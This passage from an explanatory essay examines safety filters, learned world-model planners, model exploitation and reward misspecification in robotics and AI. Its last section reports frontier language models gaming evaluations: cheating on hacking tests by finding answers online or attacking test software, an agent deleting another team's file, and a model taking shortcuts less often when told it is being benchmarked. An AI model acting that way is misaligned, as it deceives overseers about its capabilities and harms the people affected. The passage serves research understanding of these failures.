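Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that action, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The system may approach the edge quickly while far away, but must slow as it gets closer, and at the edge h may not fall further. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) states the main theorem: if every state has at least one acceptable action, a controller that always picks acceptable actions, and varies them smoothly enough, never lets the system leave the safe set. Picking the acceptable action closest to the desired one is a small optimization problem that a computer can solve in real time. Finding h is the hard part. One method is to choose an emergency manoeuvre, such as full braking, and let h be the smallest safety margin that would occur during it.

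### A car, an obstacle and the wrong brakes

For a car with an obstacle ahead, this method gives

h = d − v² / (2b)

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed and b is the strongest braking available. The term v²/(2b) is the stopping distance, so h is the room that would be left after an emergency stop. If the filter assumes braking of 5 metres per second squared, then at 20 metres it allows a speed of √(2 × 5 × 20), or 14.1 metres per second.

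With the simple choice α(h) = h, the condition requires braking of at least b(1 − h/v). For a car travelling at 14.1 metres per second, that means:

| Distance to obstacle (m) | Room left after a stop, h (m) | Least braking the filter accepts (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | None, and the car may speed up by 2.1 |
| 30 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 0 | 5.0 |

Suppose the road is wet and the true braking is only 3 metres per second squared. The highest safe speed at 20 metres is then √(2 × 3 × 20), or about 11.0 metres per second. A car that reaches that point at 14.1 metres per second needs 33 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 8.9 metres per second, or 32 kilometres per hour. The filter enforced the hard constraint correctly, but one number in the model was wrong. The error may only become apparent when the car first brakes hard, too late to avoid the collision.

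A bound on the error restores the guarantee. If engineers can show that braking never falls below 3, they can use 3 in the formula, and the car will stop in time on every road the bound covers. On a dry road, however, the car then has to approach more than a fifth slower than necessary. Allowing for a reaction delay of a tenth of a second and an error of one metre in the measured distance lowers the limit from 11.0 to 10.4. If the bound also has to cover ice, with braking of 1, the limit drops to 6.3 even without those allowances. Without any lower bound on braking, no speed above zero is provably safe.

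Wabersich and Zeilinger do something similar for every step of a backup plan. Prediction errors build up, so their filter leaves a wider margin at each later step. Their settings imply that the limits on the terminal safe set shrink by 38% over a 20-step plan. They tested the filter in a simulation where a learning method had to swing a pendulum upright, to 180 degrees, without passing 185. It learned the task in eight attempts without breaking the limit, but did break it when run without the filter.

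Their theorem guarantees safety at a chosen probability, as long as a first safe plan exists and the model's error stays within a sufficiently small bound at all times. For the pendulum, they chose the margins by running random simulations. Wabersich and Zeilinger later warned in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) that even minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make such a filter fail. They added a recovery procedure with soft constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back towards states where the original filter works.

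### Tests on real machines

Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) tested such a filter at high speed in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, using a 1:28 scale radio-controlled car on a track 80 centimetres wide. Cameras tracked the car's position, and the filter computed a new 60-step backup plan 80 times a second, each covering three quarters of a second. A person drove with a joystick, first normally and then badly on purpose, failing to steer round corners and swerving towards the wall. The filter kept the car on the track throughout the reported lap and barely changed the driver's sensible commands.

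A neural network then learned to drive on the real track. At first it tried to cut corners, and the filter had to intervene repeatedly. After several rounds of training, the filter hardly had to intervene.

The proof doesn't fully cover this car. With hard constraints, the optimizer returns no plan when none satisfies them, but a moving car still needs a steering command. To make sure that the optimizer always returned a plan, Tearle and his colleagues turned the track limits and the terminal condition into soft constraints. Their terminal safe set also loses its strict guarantee where the track's curvature changes, although they found that the controller worked well in practice.

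Robot arms that work beside people are closer to LeCun's household robots. An earlier method, in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022), guaranteed that an arm would stop before a collision could occur. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, instead allow contact that is too gentle to injure. Their shield repeats these steps in every control cycle:

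1. It adds an emergency stop to the end of the arm's next intended movement.
2. It computes every position that the arm and each part of the person's body could reach in that time.
3. Where the two could meet, it checks whether the person could be clamped against a table, a wall or another part of the arm. A person who can move away freely can tolerate up to 20 times as much contact force.
4. It compares the arm's kinetic energy with the pain and injury limits for that body part and type of contact.
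5. If the movement passes, the arm carries it out. If not, the arm makes the last emergency stop that passed the check.

Thumm and colleagues report that contact energies stayed below the injury thresholds and that the arm worked significantly faster than with earlier methods. They note that the guarantee assumes the sensors can locate the person within a known error, and their experiments used a motion-tracking system to do this. It also assumes that no body part approaches the arm faster than 1.6 metres per second and that the person does not actively move into a painful contact. Finally, the shield needs a map of every object that could trap someone.

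Even this narrow rule was hard to write down. The industrial standard for such robots treats any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe. Thumm and colleagues point out that a heavy arm can exceed the force limits at that speed, and that the rule covers only blunt surfaces.

### When the unsafe states are learned

The race car's rule was a formula about positions, and most of the arm's rule was too. LeCun's robot would have to apply its rules to the abstract summary, or latent state, that its world model learns from video. Nobody can write "the bag has spilled" as a formula over the hundreds of numbers in such a summary.

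Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore learned the unsafe set from labels. People marked images in which something had already gone wrong, and a classifier ℓ learned to give a negative score to the matching latent states z. The filter then needs to know which other states lead there unavoidably. It computes a value V with this rule:

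V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(next state after a) }

A state has a negative value if it is already a failure, or if even the best action leads to a state with a negative value. The filter predicts the state that each proposed action would lead to, and takes over when that state's value is too low. In practice, a neural network learns an approximation of the value function V from sequences that the world model generates.

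One test directly compared a soft penalty with the latent filter, using the same world model for both. A simulated arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. A policy whose objective included a penalty for toppling them did so in 36% of 50 runs. Adding the filter reduced this to 20%. In all the other runs, with or without the filter, the arm lifted the block safely.

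The hardware test used a robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed deliberate spills. They then tested the filter on a policy that tended to lift the bag by the wrong end. The policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and in 3 of those 4 only one Skittle fell out. The filter also worked with bags of other colours and a different tablecloth, but it failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose stiffer bags behave differently when lifted. Nakamura and colleagues write that their implementation "currently lacks formal assurances", because the world model, the classifier and the value function may each contain errors.

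Gaps in the training data can make such a filter too cautious or not cautious enough. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a simulated car's world model without any right turns, the filter wrongly classified some states as unrecoverable because only a right turn could have saved the car. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes the more dangerous case, in which the world model was trained without examples of the robot entering the failure region. When the model simulated the robot going in, it predicted that the robot would suddenly jump to a safe place.

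*AnySafe* (2025) lets a user set a new constraint while the robot is running by giving the robot's safety filter an image of what to avoid. This helps with correction after deployment, but the user still has to think of the danger and have a picture of it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) that a latent state can hold enough information for the task but not enough for safety. If it doesn't distinguish a toddler from a cushion, a filter that relies on it will either stop the robot for both or let it drive into both.

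Mootz, Amani and Akhavian quantify this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (November 2026). They sort recorded actions into cells, each holding similar actions taken in similar latent states. The overlap is the share of safe actions that fall in a cell with at least one unsafe action. If 200 of 1,000 safe actions fall in such cells, the overlap is 20%. They prove that a filter making one decision per cell must refuse at least that share of safe actions to block every unsafe action in the data.

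The study compared three ways of using safety labels: training a classifier on the finished world model's latent state, adding the labels to the world model's own training, or training a separate encoder, a network that summarises the sensor data for the filter. In a simulated navigation task, the separate encoder had the lowest overlap, and its filter rejected the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. This gives some support for keeping safety in a separate module, but that module was itself learned from labelled examples.

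These filters can also offer a statistical guarantee. Engineers keep some examples of unsafe actions out of the filter's training data, then use them to set its threshold so that a new unsafe action gets through with at most a chosen probability. A limit of 1% needs at least 99 such examples, and a limit of 0.1% needs 999. Engineers could collect that many examples of a robot spilling sweets, but examples of a robot injuring children would have to come from simulation. The limit applies to each unsafe action, so at 1% a robot that proposes thousands of them may still carry out dozens.

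The guarantee also requires that future unsafe actions could have come from the same random draw as the examples. Mootz and colleagues kept the planner fixed. If a planner searched for plans that minimize its objective and pass the filter, it would tend to find unsafe actions that the filter wrongly passes, and the 1% limit would no longer hold.

### From robots to AI in general

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and others propose extending such guarantees to AI as a whole. Their approach requires three components: a world model that describes how the AI could affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states what must not happen, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification, though it can leave out others,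 and should err on the side of caution where feasible.

A safety filter for a race car is a small example of the same idea. The car's equations are the world model, the track limits are the specification, and the search for a backup plan serves as the verifier. It also shares the same weakness, because a guarantee "according to the world model" depends on the model having an accurate figure for the brakes. A model can also be too cautious. If it included everything a person might do after reading an AI's advice, it would include some disasters for almost any advice, and the verifier would reject almost all of it. The proposal's best answer is that the level of detail can depend on the use, which makes it more convincing for a power plant's controller than for a general assistant.

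In 2026 the general version is still a research programme. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (February 2026) argues that future agents "should learn verifiable world models". It cites progress on separate pieces, such as learned models with measurable error and methods for turning learned summaries into symbols that a verifier can handle, and presents combining them in one framework as a goal. Nine months later, Mootz and colleagues were measuring how many safe actions a filter has to refuse when a simulated ball rolls past a block, which gives an idea of how much work remains.

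A goal such as "do not harm people" lacks most of what the robot guarantees rely on:

| What the guarantee needs | Race car or robot arm | "Do not harm people" |
|---|---|---|
| A state that sensors can measure within a known error | Position and speed | Health, fear, debt or trust, which sensors mostly can't measure |
| A written boundary between safe and unsafe | Track edges, energy limits for each body part | No agreed formula |
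| A model whose error has a known limit | Equations of motion | No known limit on how people will react |
| A safe state to end in | The middle of the track, a stopped arm | Often none, since stopping can also do harm |
| Enough control to correct small errors | Steering and brakes | Little, since nobody can recall a message once someone has read it |

Of these, the safe state to end in may be the hardest to replace. Stopping is usually harmless for a robot arm, but not for a robot helping someone down the stairs or a system running a hospital's ventilation. Designers of such systems would first have to build a safe fallback.

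LeCun's guardrails could still guarantee protection against some physical dangers, such as collisions, crushing and excessive force, if designers enforced them as constraints on measured quantities. Thumm and colleagues did this by replacing "harm" with kinetic energy, which engineers can calculate. But their shield covers only the harm that kinetic energy measures, so a robot that passed every check could still gently hand a toddler a cup of scalding tea.

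## Experiments with planners that use learned world models

Researchers have built the world model and the planner from LeCun's design and used them to move objects with real robot arms. The main systems from Meta and AMI Labs have no guardrail cost and choose plans only by how close each one comes to a goal. In 2026, two other groups added safety rules to planners of this kind and tested them in simulation.

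### V-JEPA 2 on real robot arms

In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, describe a world model they trained in two steps. They first trained an encoder to turn video into abstract summaries, using more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip, and the network had to predict a summary of what was missing.

Such video doesn't show what a robot's actions will do. The team therefore froze the encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"), on just under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. This network predicts the next summary from the current one and a movement of the gripper. The recordings included failed attempts, and the attempts weren't labeled as successes or failures.

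A person sets the task by supplying an image of the desired result. The planner then minimizes

cost = ‖z(predicted) − z(goal)‖₁

which is the sum of the absolute differences between the summary predicted for the end of the plan and the summary of the goal image. To search, it samples actions at random, keeps those with the lowest cost, samples again close to them, and repeats. This is the cross-entropy method. The arm replans after each action, as in other forms of MPC. In a timed test with 800 samples and ten rounds, planning each action took 16 seconds, and the planner looked only one action ahead.

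Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model that copies demonstrations instead of planning. The averages were:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
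| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

For the pick-and-place tasks, the planner also received two intermediate images, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

V-JEPA 2-AC has no guardrail cost, critic or configurator. Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 centimetres, but only because the training data contained few larger movements. A hand between the gripper and the cup would affect the cost only by making the scene look less like the goal image.

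### Larger models and longer tasks

The strongest successor on real robots is RoboJEPA, an 8-billion-parameter model from Zholus and colleagues. Given a single image of the final result and no intermediate ones, it grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50% and picked and placed them in 27%. π0.5, a leading model that follows text instructions, scored 5%, 0% and 53% on the same tasks, though the two models were trained differently and received their goals in different forms.

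Zholus and colleagues also found that models gained abilities in a regular order as training computation increased. In simulation, the models first learned to move the arm, then to move it while holding something, then to get round an obstacle. Only models trained with more than about 10²² operations could push an object towards a target. This matters for guardrails, because they can't detect that a plan will make a cup fall if the model can't yet predict what happens when the arm pushes the cup.

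How a model represents a scene also makes a large difference. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which predicts in terms of objects, reached 86.1% success on simulated robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, the model family that supplies RoboJEPA's encoder. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, warn that the distance between two summaries may not reflect how close an outcome is to the goal. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes "physical representation laziness", where the encoder omits physical information that planning needs. Extra training on physical quantities reduced the problem and let the planner apply explicit physical rules.

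High benchmark scores often come from short tasks. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang et al., 2026) reports 98% success on Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan et al., 2026) tested planners on the whole task from the starting position, whereas earlier studies had used shorter segments. Its own planner succeeded 52% of the time, and three existing planners succeeded less than 3% of the time. The models differ, so task length may not explain the whole gap, but *Skill-JEPA* (2026) also reports lower success for more distant goals. In a simulated maze, success fell from 71–90% for goals one cell away to 3–11% for goals four cells away.

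Nath and colleagues also tested their system on a simulated two-joint arm, changing one part at a time. The full system succeeded in 83.5% of runs. When they kept the world model but replaced the gradient-based search with the cross-entropy method, success fell to 57%. When they instead trained the world model to predict only one step ahead, it fell to 24.5%, so a model that predicts the next step well may still be unreliable for planning many steps. Zholus and colleagues likewise had to train on ten-step predictions before larger models became reliably better at getting around obstacles.

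### Why search finds a model's mistakes

A planner can choose a bad plan even if its world model is accurate on average. Suppose every route has a true cost of 10, and each prediction is off by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1. If the planner compares ten routes, the lowest predicted cost will be about 8.5 on average. If it compares a thousand, it will be about 6.8. The difference from 10 is entirely prediction error, and it grows on average as the planner compares more routes.

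Researchers call this model exploitation. It affects guardrails as well as tasks, because a search over thousands of routes past the toddler favours those whose danger the model underestimates.

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, a study that LeCun co-wrote, measured the effect. They ran plans in a simulator and compared the true result with the predicted one:

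gap = true distance from the goal − predicted distance from the goal

A large positive gap means the plan looked much better in the model than it really was. On 50 unseen maze trajectories, a gradient-based planner kept lowering the predicted distance but not the true distance, so the gap grew during the search. The cross-entropy method produced almost no gap. Exploitation therefore depends on the search method as well as the model, and LeCun's differentiable modules are meant to allow gradient-based search, the method that did badly here.

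Agrawal and colleagues tried two ways of retraining the world model. In online training, they carried out the planner's own plans in the simulator, recorded what really happened and added these recordings to the training data. In adversarial training, they looked for the small changes to recorded states and actions that most increased the prediction error, then trained the model on the changed versions. These are the success rates:

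| Task | Gradient search, original model | After online training | After adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Maze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Two-joint arm | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

Online training did not reduce the gap and improved success only in the maze, even though it exposes the model to its planner's mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data and computing power alone will not make gradient-based planning work. Adversarial training reduced the gap, and with it gradient search matched or beat the cross-entropy method on these four tasks in about a tenth of the time.

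The only objective in these tests was distance from a goal. Engineers notice when a planner exploits an error about the goal, because it misses the goal. But a planner that exploits an error in a guardrail's inputs may still reach the goal, so the problem would not show up in success rates.

### Penalties for uncertainty

Designers can also discourage plans whose outcomes the model can't predict well, by adding a term to the cost:

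plan cost = task cost + guardrail cost + β × uncertainty

The number β sets how cautious the planner is. RoboJEPA makes a single prediction for each plan, so designers would have to add a measure of confidence. *VJEPA* (2026) proposes a version of LeCun's architecture that predicts a range of futures with probabilities. However, *From Generation to Simulation*, a 2026 survey, notes that the evidence for it so far consists of theory and toy experiments.

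A simpler method is to train several world models and measure how much they disagree. Suppose three models predict total costs of 2, 3 and 19 for the route across the rug, and all three predict 9 for the route behind the sofa. The averages are 8 and 9, so a planner without the extra term chooses the rug route. If the uncertainty is the difference between the highest and lowest prediction and β is 1, the rug route's cost rises to 8 + 17 = 25 while the sofa route's stays at 9, so the planner goes behind the sofa.

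This works only if the models' predictions differ. If the models were all trained on recordings without toddlers, they might all predict a cost of 2 for the rug, and the penalty would be zero. Wang and colleagues note in their October 2026 survey that uncertainty estimates can get worse when conditions differ from the training data. The penalty is also soft, and a high β would make the robot avoid unfamiliar but harmless routes.

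### Planners with a safety rule

Earlier researchers gave planners a separate safety cost. Wang and colleagues use SafeDreamer, from 2023, to represent defences at the planning stage. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) sets out the usual form of the problem, in which the agent maximizes its reward while keeping its expected total safety cost below a limit. This limit is weaker than a ban because it applies to an average. If later costs are not discounted, an average limit of 1 point per delivery would let the tea robot incur the 20-point penalty on one delivery in twenty.

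Nath and colleagues instead made safety a constraint on every predicted state. Their system builds on the method of *LeWorldModel* (2026), a small world model with 15 million parameters that LeCun helped develop. They trained a classifier to recognize forbidden states from images labelled using the simulator's data. They then measured the errors of the world model and the classifier on held-out examples and used those errors to set safety margins. The planner had to keep every predicted state on the safe side of the rule by at least the margin.

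They tested about 35 starting positions and goals per task. The table shows how often the robot obeyed the rule:

| Task and rule | No rule in the planner | Rule without margins for prediction error | Rule with margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm, limits on one joint's angle | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Moving a cube, gripper below 9 cm | 0% | 31% | 94% |
| Moving a rope with two arms, avoiding an obstacle | 54% | 69% | 100% |

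The cube result supports LeCun's claim that designers can change behaviour by changing the objective. The world model's training had left the arm tending to lift the cube high, and a rule added afterwards mostly stopped it. But the same rule without margins failed more than two-thirds of the time, even though the planner treated it as a hard constraint and also had to stay among familiar states. The full method did little harm to performance. With it, the robots reached the goal in 97% of cube runs, up from 83% with no rule, and in 89% of rope runs, down from 100%.

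Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Shield*, studied simulated parking with an overhead camera, using LeWorldModel to predict the results of steering and braking. They ran 96 trials with a car, 96 with a tractor and trailer, and 96 with a car in a photorealistic copy of a real car park. They counted a trial as unsafe if the vehicle hit something, left the permitted area or jackknifed.

One of the planners tested had a soft penalty much like a guardrail cost. A trained network predicted the distance to the nearest obstacle, and any plan with a predicted collision received a large penalty. The planner was unsafe in 36.5% of car episodes, 41.7% of trailer episodes and 12.5% of episodes in the realistic car park.

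Their own system replaces the penalty with a hard check:

1. The world model predicts the abstract states that would follow from a series of actions.
2. A second network turns these into positions and angles, while a third marks unsafe areas in the current camera image.
3. The system widens the predicted path by a margin. The team set this margin so that it covered the errors in about 95% of 1,000 held-out recordings.
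4. It accepts actions only as long as the widened path stays safe and the vehicle could still stop safely afterwards.

The planner forms its final plan by averaging many candidates, so the system checks the average as well. Without this check, it might average a plan that passes an obstacle on the left with one that passes on the right and drive straight into the obstacle.

This system had no unsafe episodes in 288 trials. It parked successfully in 84%, 82% and 99% of trials in the three settings, compared with 29%, 35% and 57% for the planner with the soft penalty. The two planners also predict danger differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a hard rule. Removing only the shield from the full system is a cleaner test, and it raised the unsafe rate with a trailer from zero to 34.4%.

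Zero failures in 288 trials are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 1%. The formal guarantee is weaker than the result. It covers at least 95% safety for one plan carried out without replanning, and only at the boundaries between actions, which are 0.2 seconds apart. It also holds only if obstacles stay still and the system has not underestimated the unsafe areas.

Model exploitation could also undermine the 95% figure. The margin is based on recordings of actions chosen by an expert or another controller, whereas the planner picks from 3,840 candidates in each planning cycle with a trailer. If the search favours plans with unusually large errors, the margin may be too small for them. Kim and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't cover all the candidates at once and requires the selected plan to resemble the recordings in the relevant statistical sense.

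### Wrong predictions and missing rules

Wang and colleagues' survey, which draws on 163 works, separates several causes of unsafe behaviour that look alike from outside. Three of them apply directly to the tea robot:

| Cause | Example | Would a better world model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | The model predicts that the toddler will crawl away, but she stays | Yes |
| Missing safety objective | The model correctly predicts that a knife will end up within her reach, but no cost counts this | No |
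| Exploitation by the planner | The model is usually right, but the search finds the one route where it is wrong | Only if it removes the errors that the search can find |

After an accident, engineers might blame the world model even though it predicted the result correctly and the cost function was at fault. In that case, more training data would not help. The survey states that "a calibrated predictor does not correct a misspecified cost". It also found few studies that trace a prediction error all the way to harm, so it is hard to say which cause is most common.

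The safety margins of Nath and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues deal with prediction error, but they can't supply a missing rule. Wang and colleagues point out that meeting every cost the designers specified doesn't show that those costs cover every hazard. The parking tests checked only for collisions, departures from the permitted area and jackknifing, so a car that stopped a centimetre from a pedestrian would have counted as safe.

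## Experiments on optimizing hand-written costs and learned critics

Even with a perfect world model, a planner would do whatever minimises its cost. Most experiments on faulty objectives use reinforcement learning, where the agent tries to raise a reward, which is a cost with the sign reversed. The results are relevant to LeCun's planner because it also looks for the actions that score best, although it would find loopholes by searching its world model rather than by making many real attempts.

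### The boat race

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats but earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that an agent with a high score would be racing well. Instead, its agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

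DeepMind (2020) explains the case as a side effect of an added reward. Points for hitting targets help an agent learn before it can finish a race, but in this case they also changed which behaviour scored best. Designers add a guardrail term to change which plan scores best, so they have to check which other plans the new term favours.

### Nine flawed objectives

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied such errors systematically in simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and in the Atari game Riverraid. For each environment, they defined a true reward and one or more flawed versions, with nine flawed versions in total. They trained agents on the flawed versions, varying the agents' size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and scored them on the true reward.

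| Error in the objective | Objectives tested | True reward fell as agents grew | The fall came abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right quantities, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong or missing quantity | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Right quantity, measured in only part of the area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Wrong weights did the least damage, which is mildly encouraging for a design that relies on weighted terms. But capability also depends on training time, not just size. In Riverraid, under a wrongly weighted objective, making the agent larger did no harm, while training it longer raised the true reward at first and then lowered it.

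The clearest abrupt change came in a traffic simulation where the agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The true goal included short journeys, but the flawed objective rewarded high average speed. Small agents let their cars merge, which slowed the others slightly. Above a certain size, agents stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. This can raise the average speed. For example, if 19 cars are on the highway and one merges, all 20 might drive at 20 metres per second. If that car stays on the ramp instead, its passenger never arrives, but the other 19 might drive at 25, which raises the average across all 20 to 23.75.

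This is a problem for LeCun's plan to start with weak systems and improve them step by step, because the smaller agents' behaviour gave little warning. It doesn't refute the plan, since testing the larger agent in the simulator would have revealed the parked cars, but engineers have to repeat the tests after every upgrade and can't extrapolate from earlier results.

Pan and colleagues also found that the flawed and true rewards usually rose and fell together, even in agents that exploited the difference. A strong planner could therefore still exploit a guardrail cost that tracked real danger well when its designer checked it against ordinary recordings.

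Two of the five failures depend on what counts as the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because early restrictions are politically damaging. In the insulin simulation, larger agents reduced the patient's health risk but spent more on insulin than the avoided emergency visits would have cost. Some patients would prefer that treatment despite the expense.

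### When the score is learned

OpenAI suggested in 2016 that agents could learn their objective from people, but warned that a neural network might give high scores to outcomes nobody wants. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a stand-in:

1. A large, fixed "gold" scorer plays the part of people. It compares 100,000 pairs of answers written by a language model and marks the better one in each.
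2. A smaller network, the proxy, learns from 90,000 of these labels to predict which answer the gold scorer would prefer.
3. The language model writes n answers to a new question, and the proxy picks its favourite. This method is called best-of-n.
4. The gold scorer rates the chosen answer, which shows how good it really is.

The more answers the proxy chooses from, the further the chosen ones move from what the language model would normally write. Gao and colleagues measure this distance as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score then follows

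R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are positive numbers that depend on the proxy. Written out, this is αd − βd². Its slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). Up to that point more optimization raises the true score, and beyond it more optimization lowers the score. At the peak the gain is α²/(4β), and at d = α/β nothing is left of it.

With α = 1 and β = 0.2, chosen here for illustration, the curve looks like this:

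| Answers compared, n | Distance, d | True gain, R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 4.44 | 0.50 |

The proxy's score rises throughout, so someone watching only that score would see steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

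Part of the shortfall comes from noise. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise with the same variance, only half of any apparent gain is real on average. Such noise slows the true gain but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra length has stopped helping.

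A larger proxy lowers β, which moves the peak further out. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, and exploited the proxy about equally. This contrasts with the traffic agents, but Gao and colleagues caution that none of their models was capable enough to manipulate the proxy on purpose, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

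Some developers skip the separate scorer and train a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimization with this method too, and the pattern matched the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Putting the objective in its own module therefore seems to make little difference to over-optimization.

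### Why a critic has the same difficulty

In LeCun's design, the critic is the proxy and the intrinsic cost is the gold scorer. The critic learns from a limited number of past states, so the planner can exploit its errors just as it exploits a world model's. A strong search will also reach states unlike any in memory, where the critic's estimate is mostly a guess.

Pan and colleagues describe a close parallel in earlier work on Atari games, where agents that optimized a frozen, learned reward got high predicted scores but low actual ones. A critic can also learn the wrong lesson from accurate records. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, cites networks trained to detect pneumonia that instead learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Similarly, the tea robot's critic might learn that a cup at the table's edge is safe in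 the morning because the toddler was at nursery every morning it recorded. It would then be wrong on a Sunday, when the toddler is at home.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Gao and colleagues kept the proxy fixed while they optimized against it, whereas LeCun's critic can go on learning. If the planner exploits an underestimate, the robot carries out the plan, records the real cost and can correct the critic, but only after the spill, and only if the intrinsic cost registers the harm. The critic is also only one term in the total cost, so a hardwired guardrail still applies to every state within the planning horizon. Finally, a planner that searches from scratch has no starting policy from which to measure d, so its designers can't use the formula to decide when to stop the search.

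The language-model experiment was easier than the real problem in one way, because Gao and colleagues treated the gold scorer as correct by definition. Even a perfect critic would only predict the intrinsic cost, so it would miss whatever the designers left out of that cost. The theorem on omitted values describes what an optimizer can do with such omissions.

### Score gaming in 2025 and 2026

Language models now game tests in far more elaborate ways than the boat did. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, on tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated computer system. All five models sometimes broke the rules, for instance by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the test software. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for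 GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automatic monitor misses some cases. It found no clear trend with capability and concluded that training methods also matter.

Other tests give very different numbers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its December results ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 games and found that a model's cheating in one setting did not predict its cheating in another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026)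 accordingly warns against combining different kinds of gaming into one rate.

Low rates may also be misleading. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, in an environment with an obvious shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

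These cases involve test scores, mostly ones that a program computes. A recent example involves a learned score. According to Rogero, OpenAI trained a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on that score mentioned goblins more often, and their answers went into the training of later models. As a result, several versions of ChatGPT mentioned these creatures excessively.

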